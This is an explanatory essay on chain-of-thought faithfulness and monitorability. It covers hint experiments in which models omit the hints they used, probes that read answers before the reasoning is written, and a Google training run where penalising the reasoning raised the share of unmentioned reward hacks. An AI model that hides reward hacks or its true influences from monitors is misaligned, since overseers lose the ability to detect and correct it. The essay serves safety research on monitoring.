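Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it produced the right numbers. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which nearly always describe carrying. Neither process rewards the model for matching its explanations to its circuits, so it can give a false account without intending to deceive.

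Parallel work is also hard to describe in steps. The model computes the estimate and the last digit in parallel, so a description that puts one before the other adds an order that wasn't in the computation.

The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce 95. Reasoning written before the answer can help, because later passes take it as input. If a model first writes that there is a 1 to carry, it can use that 1 when it adds the tens. The text is then part of the computation, even if it doesn't show how the model added 6 and 9.

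A written explanation can also mislead by leaving out a parallel path. In another test, researchers gave Claude the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of the abdomen, and had it choose one more symptom to ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were the main influence on that choice, but features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits those disorders. Its original explanation mentioned only preeclampsia, though a doctor would probably have wanted to know about both possibilities.

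### Faithfulness and monitoring

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports the computation that produced the answer. People who oversee AI systems often need only monitorability, which is less demanding. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well one can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning can help with this even if it describes the computation badly.

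*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring the text on legibility, which is whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The school method of addition would probably score well on both because it is a clear, complete and valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, even though the model didn't use that method.

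A reader can safely use the explanation to check the sum, but not to predict the model's mistakes. If the model really carried, we would expect errors mainly in sums that need a carry. But if its estimate were sometimes off by more than 5, it could also get 31 + 42, which needs no carry, wrong by exactly 10 and answer 63 or 83.

A monitor, which may be a person or another model, usually looks for problems such as cheating or a plan to exceed instructions. Written reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat even when it is wrong about arithmetic, and it can omit the one step the monitor needed while describing a hundred others accurately.

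### Is the answer there before the reasoning?

If a model has already settled on an answer, the reasoning that follows may have little effect on it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems. At many points in each piece of reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

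- A probe read the model's internal vectors up to that point.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either named the answer it indicated or replied that there wasn't one yet.

On MMLU, the first two methods were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The next table compares how quickly their accuracy rose. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the model's internal state or its forced answers did.

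| Model and questions | Probe compared with text | Forced answer compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its internal state strongly favours one answer. DeepSeek-R1 did this much less on the hard questions of GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS, but its measured level of performative reasoning on GPQA-Diamond was still about half that on MMLU.

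The measure compares rates of improvement, so it can be near zero even if the probe stays ahead of the text throughout. The reader could also reply that there was no answer yet, so a cautious reader would do so even when the text already favored one answer.

When the researchers interrupt the model to force an answer, it runs new passes and may work out the answer only then. A correct forced answer shows that the model no longer needed the rest of the text, but not that it had the answer ready before the interruption. The probe avoids this problem, but the successful version combined the vectors from many positions. Simple linear probes on single vectors performed near chance, so the answer was recoverable from the run as a whole but not reliably from any one vector.

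The most important practical result may be that stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe could read the answer early in the reasoning of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model can therefore need written steps for a question that a large model can answer with hardly any.

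*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that cut models' reasoning short in 11 languages. The models often reached the right answer before the reasoning was complete. This happened more often in languages with plenty of training data and less often on harder benchmarks. The models' internal predictions developed in much the same way in every language.

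### How far ahead do models plan?

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that require many steps. In Parity, the model decides whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. In another task, it decides whether a path joins two points, given a list of connections between points. The researchers trained a small network to predict the final answer from the model's vectors at each point in its reasoning.

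On Parity, the probe's accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. On the path task, the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. The models also did little better than guessing on these two tasks when they had to answer without reasoning, so they probably didn't have the answer early in a form the probe couldn't read.

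On simpler tasks, the early vectors contained a rough hint of the answer, but the prediction became stable only near the end. Xu and colleagues interpret the hint as pattern matching rather than a precise plan. They also used such signals to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning entirely, which it could do up to 16.2% of the time with almost no loss of accuracy.

These results fit those of Boppana and colleagues. When a few layers are enough to find the answer, it often appears early and much of the text is unnecessary, but an answer that depends on a long chain of steps appears when the written chain is nearly complete.

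An early answer alone isn't evidence of parallel work, because a model needs only a single lookup to recall one fact before writing a page about it. An early answer does show that the model has spare capacity in later passes, since they no longer have to find the answer. The probes in these studies test only for the answer, so they don't show what else those passes compute.

### Parallel pathways while the model writes

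When a model does rely on its text, it uses the text as external memory and reads earlier steps back in. Pan and colleagues describe work that found an "iteration head", an attention head that looks up the last step the model wrote in order to produce the next one. For example, it attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

A model may use more than the reasoning it has written so far to produce the next step. Dutta and colleagues studied a Llama-2 model in 2024 as it reasoned in writing about invented categories. They reported that several pathways produced answers in parallel, some using the original question and others using the reasoning written so far. The pathways worked on the same problem, so this is a weaker form of parallel computation than answering two unrelated questions at once.

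Parallel computation complicates a common test of faithfulness, in which researchers change a written step and check whether the final answer changes too. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have used the step along with a second path that was enough by itself to produce the answer. Researchers would have to block both paths, separately and together, to tell which happened.

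### The hint experiments

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that the model used. They added hints about the answer to prompts and looked at cases where the model had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so in most cases someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had influenced the answer.

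The omission of the hint alone doesn't support the conclusion that one part of the network solved the problem while another part handled the hint, because a purely serial process could produce the same text. The model could read the hint, adopt its answer, and then write an argument for that answer. It could also have used the hint in only one of the hundreds of passes that generated the reasoning, and done nothing else in that pass. Or training may have taught the model that good solutions don't mention hints, in which case the omission has little to do with how its layers divide the work.

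Evidence of parallel work would have to come from inside a forward pass. Suppose the hint points to C, but the model would choose B without it. Researchers would need to find both answers active in a single run before they intervened, as "rabbit" and "habit" were in the rhyming couplet.

The hint figures measure how often the text omits a known influence. They matter for monitoring because a monitor who needs to know about that influence can't learn of it from the text, whether the computation behind the omission was parallel or serial.

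### What has to pass through the text

There is also a strong argument for trusting written reasoning on hard tasks. It is associated with Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. In a standard transformer, one forward pass has limited serial depth, and a longer chain of steps can continue only through written tokens.
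2. If a task needs such a chain, the model therefore has to write down intermediate results.
3. If people can understand what the model writes, they can follow at least those results.

This argument predicts the results on Parity and the path task, as well as the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. But it concerns the shortest chain of steps that would solve a task, which can be much shorter than the one a person would use. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that searches for a path through a tree by working back from the goal, one level per layer. At the same time, it works out sections of the path in parallel and stores them at other positions. Joining finished sections takes fewer rounds than following the whole path link by link.

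Whether a model needs written reasoning to compute parity depends a lot on its training. A network with a fixed number of layers can count digits in parallel and check whether the total is even, so the task is well within the theoretical limits of a single pass. The models that Xu and colleagues tested had not learned to do this reliably, so they needed the written reasoning, but a better-trained model of the same depth might not need it.

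The third step is the least secure because it isn't about architecture. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* warns that written reasoning may not stay understandable to people as companies change how they train and build models. Korbak and colleagues themselves say that monitoring lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

Even when all three steps of the argument hold, the text only has to include the results that a later pass needs. If a model compares five options in one pass and writes down the best, the text needn't mention the other four. The argument therefore gives us reason to expect a written record of the serial reasoning, but almost no reason to expect one of the parallel reasoning.

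### Judgements that fit in one pass

Some decisions that matter for safety need very few sequential steps. Following a hint takes about as much work as recalling a fact. A model may need pages of reasoning to write a program but only a few layers to decide whether to solve the problem properly or take a shortcut, so it can write down the program's logic without writing down that decision.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied one such decision, whether a model will call an external tool. A simple linear probe on the model's vectors could predict the choice with high confidence before the model acted, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the vectors toward the opposite choice, the model changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. Its reasoning then often justified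 the new choice rather than resisting it.

The interventions make this better evidence than the probe alone, because the probe might only have detected which kinds of request usually call for a tool. Still, the range from 7% to 79% is very wide, and the interventions may be stronger than anything that occurs in normal use. At the low end, the early signal may only be a tendency that the reasoning can override.

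Boppana and colleagues found signs that written deliberation can be genuine. Passages in which a model backtracks or expresses a sudden realization appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large shift between answers. The passages and shifts did not consistently occur at the same moment, so such a passage is better evidence that the model was uncertain about the question than of when it switched answers.

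How much a monitor can infer from a concern's absence in the written reasoning therefore depends on the task. If a plan would take a long chain of dependent steps and the reasoning shows no trace of them, that is some evidence that the model didn't form the plan. If a decision takes one lookup, its absence from the text is very weak evidence that the model didn't make it. The no-CoT time horizon, about three minutes of human work for GPT-5.5, is a rough guide to the boundary between these cases, although it mixes width with depth. Monitors can check short judgements by looking at the model's actions or by using tools that read its internal state, such as the J-lens.

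### What if the pass gets deeper?

The necessity argument weakens gradually as a pass gains depth. Suppose a task takes 40 dependent steps and one pass can do four. The model then needs at least ten passes in a row, with nine intermediate results written down between them. If recurrent depth doubles the number of steps per pass to eight, five passes and four written results are enough. The model can also now make judgements that take five to eight steps without writing down any intermediate results.

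Doubling the depth would reduce the written reasoning that the architecture guarantees, but it wouldn't necessarily halve the reasoning that people see, because models usually write far more than this minimum. The rest depends on how the model was trained. With continuous thoughts, or with enough loops, the guaranteed part could disappear.

This is why reports about GPT-6 Astra caused such concern. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. If Astra's depth is limited as OpenAI has stated, the argument would still hold for long tasks. Jakub Pachocki, who stated the limit, also co-wrote the position paper with Korbak. Some of the critics Hashim describes object less to the amount of depth than to the precedent of giving up any monitorability for performance.

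Factors other than depth can also move the boundary. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text better, and after some changes in architecture. Ordinary progress in pretraining can therefore shift work from the text into the forward pass. The researchers treat the ability to reason without written steps as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the UK institute's pre-release tests. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

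### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can also become less informative even when the amount the model can do in one pass stays the same. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

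Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

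A rough calculation helps to put these figures together. Imagine 1,000 hacks at the start, and assume that their number rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | about 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | about 459 |

On these assumptions, silent hacks became about four times as common, while the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. Someone who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The reasoning was still useful because it revealed nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end.

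Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. If training had simply taught the model to hack without reasoning in writing, mentions should have fallen there too, so the comparison suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the other run. The initial 11.2% indicates that the model could already hack silently at the start, and the penalty changed how often it did so. The runs were similar but not identical, and with only one of each, some of the difference could be chance.

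The two causes need different precautions. If models can do more in a single pass, developers can measure that with no-CoT tests and limit depth. Neither step would have prevented Google's problem, because it came from the training signal. The remedy for that is to keep penalties from affecting the reasoning.

The causes can also occur together. Besides reasoning without written steps, OpenAI tracks how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew when the model came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A model with a short serial depth could still have a lot of this control, so a developer who measures only depth could miss it.
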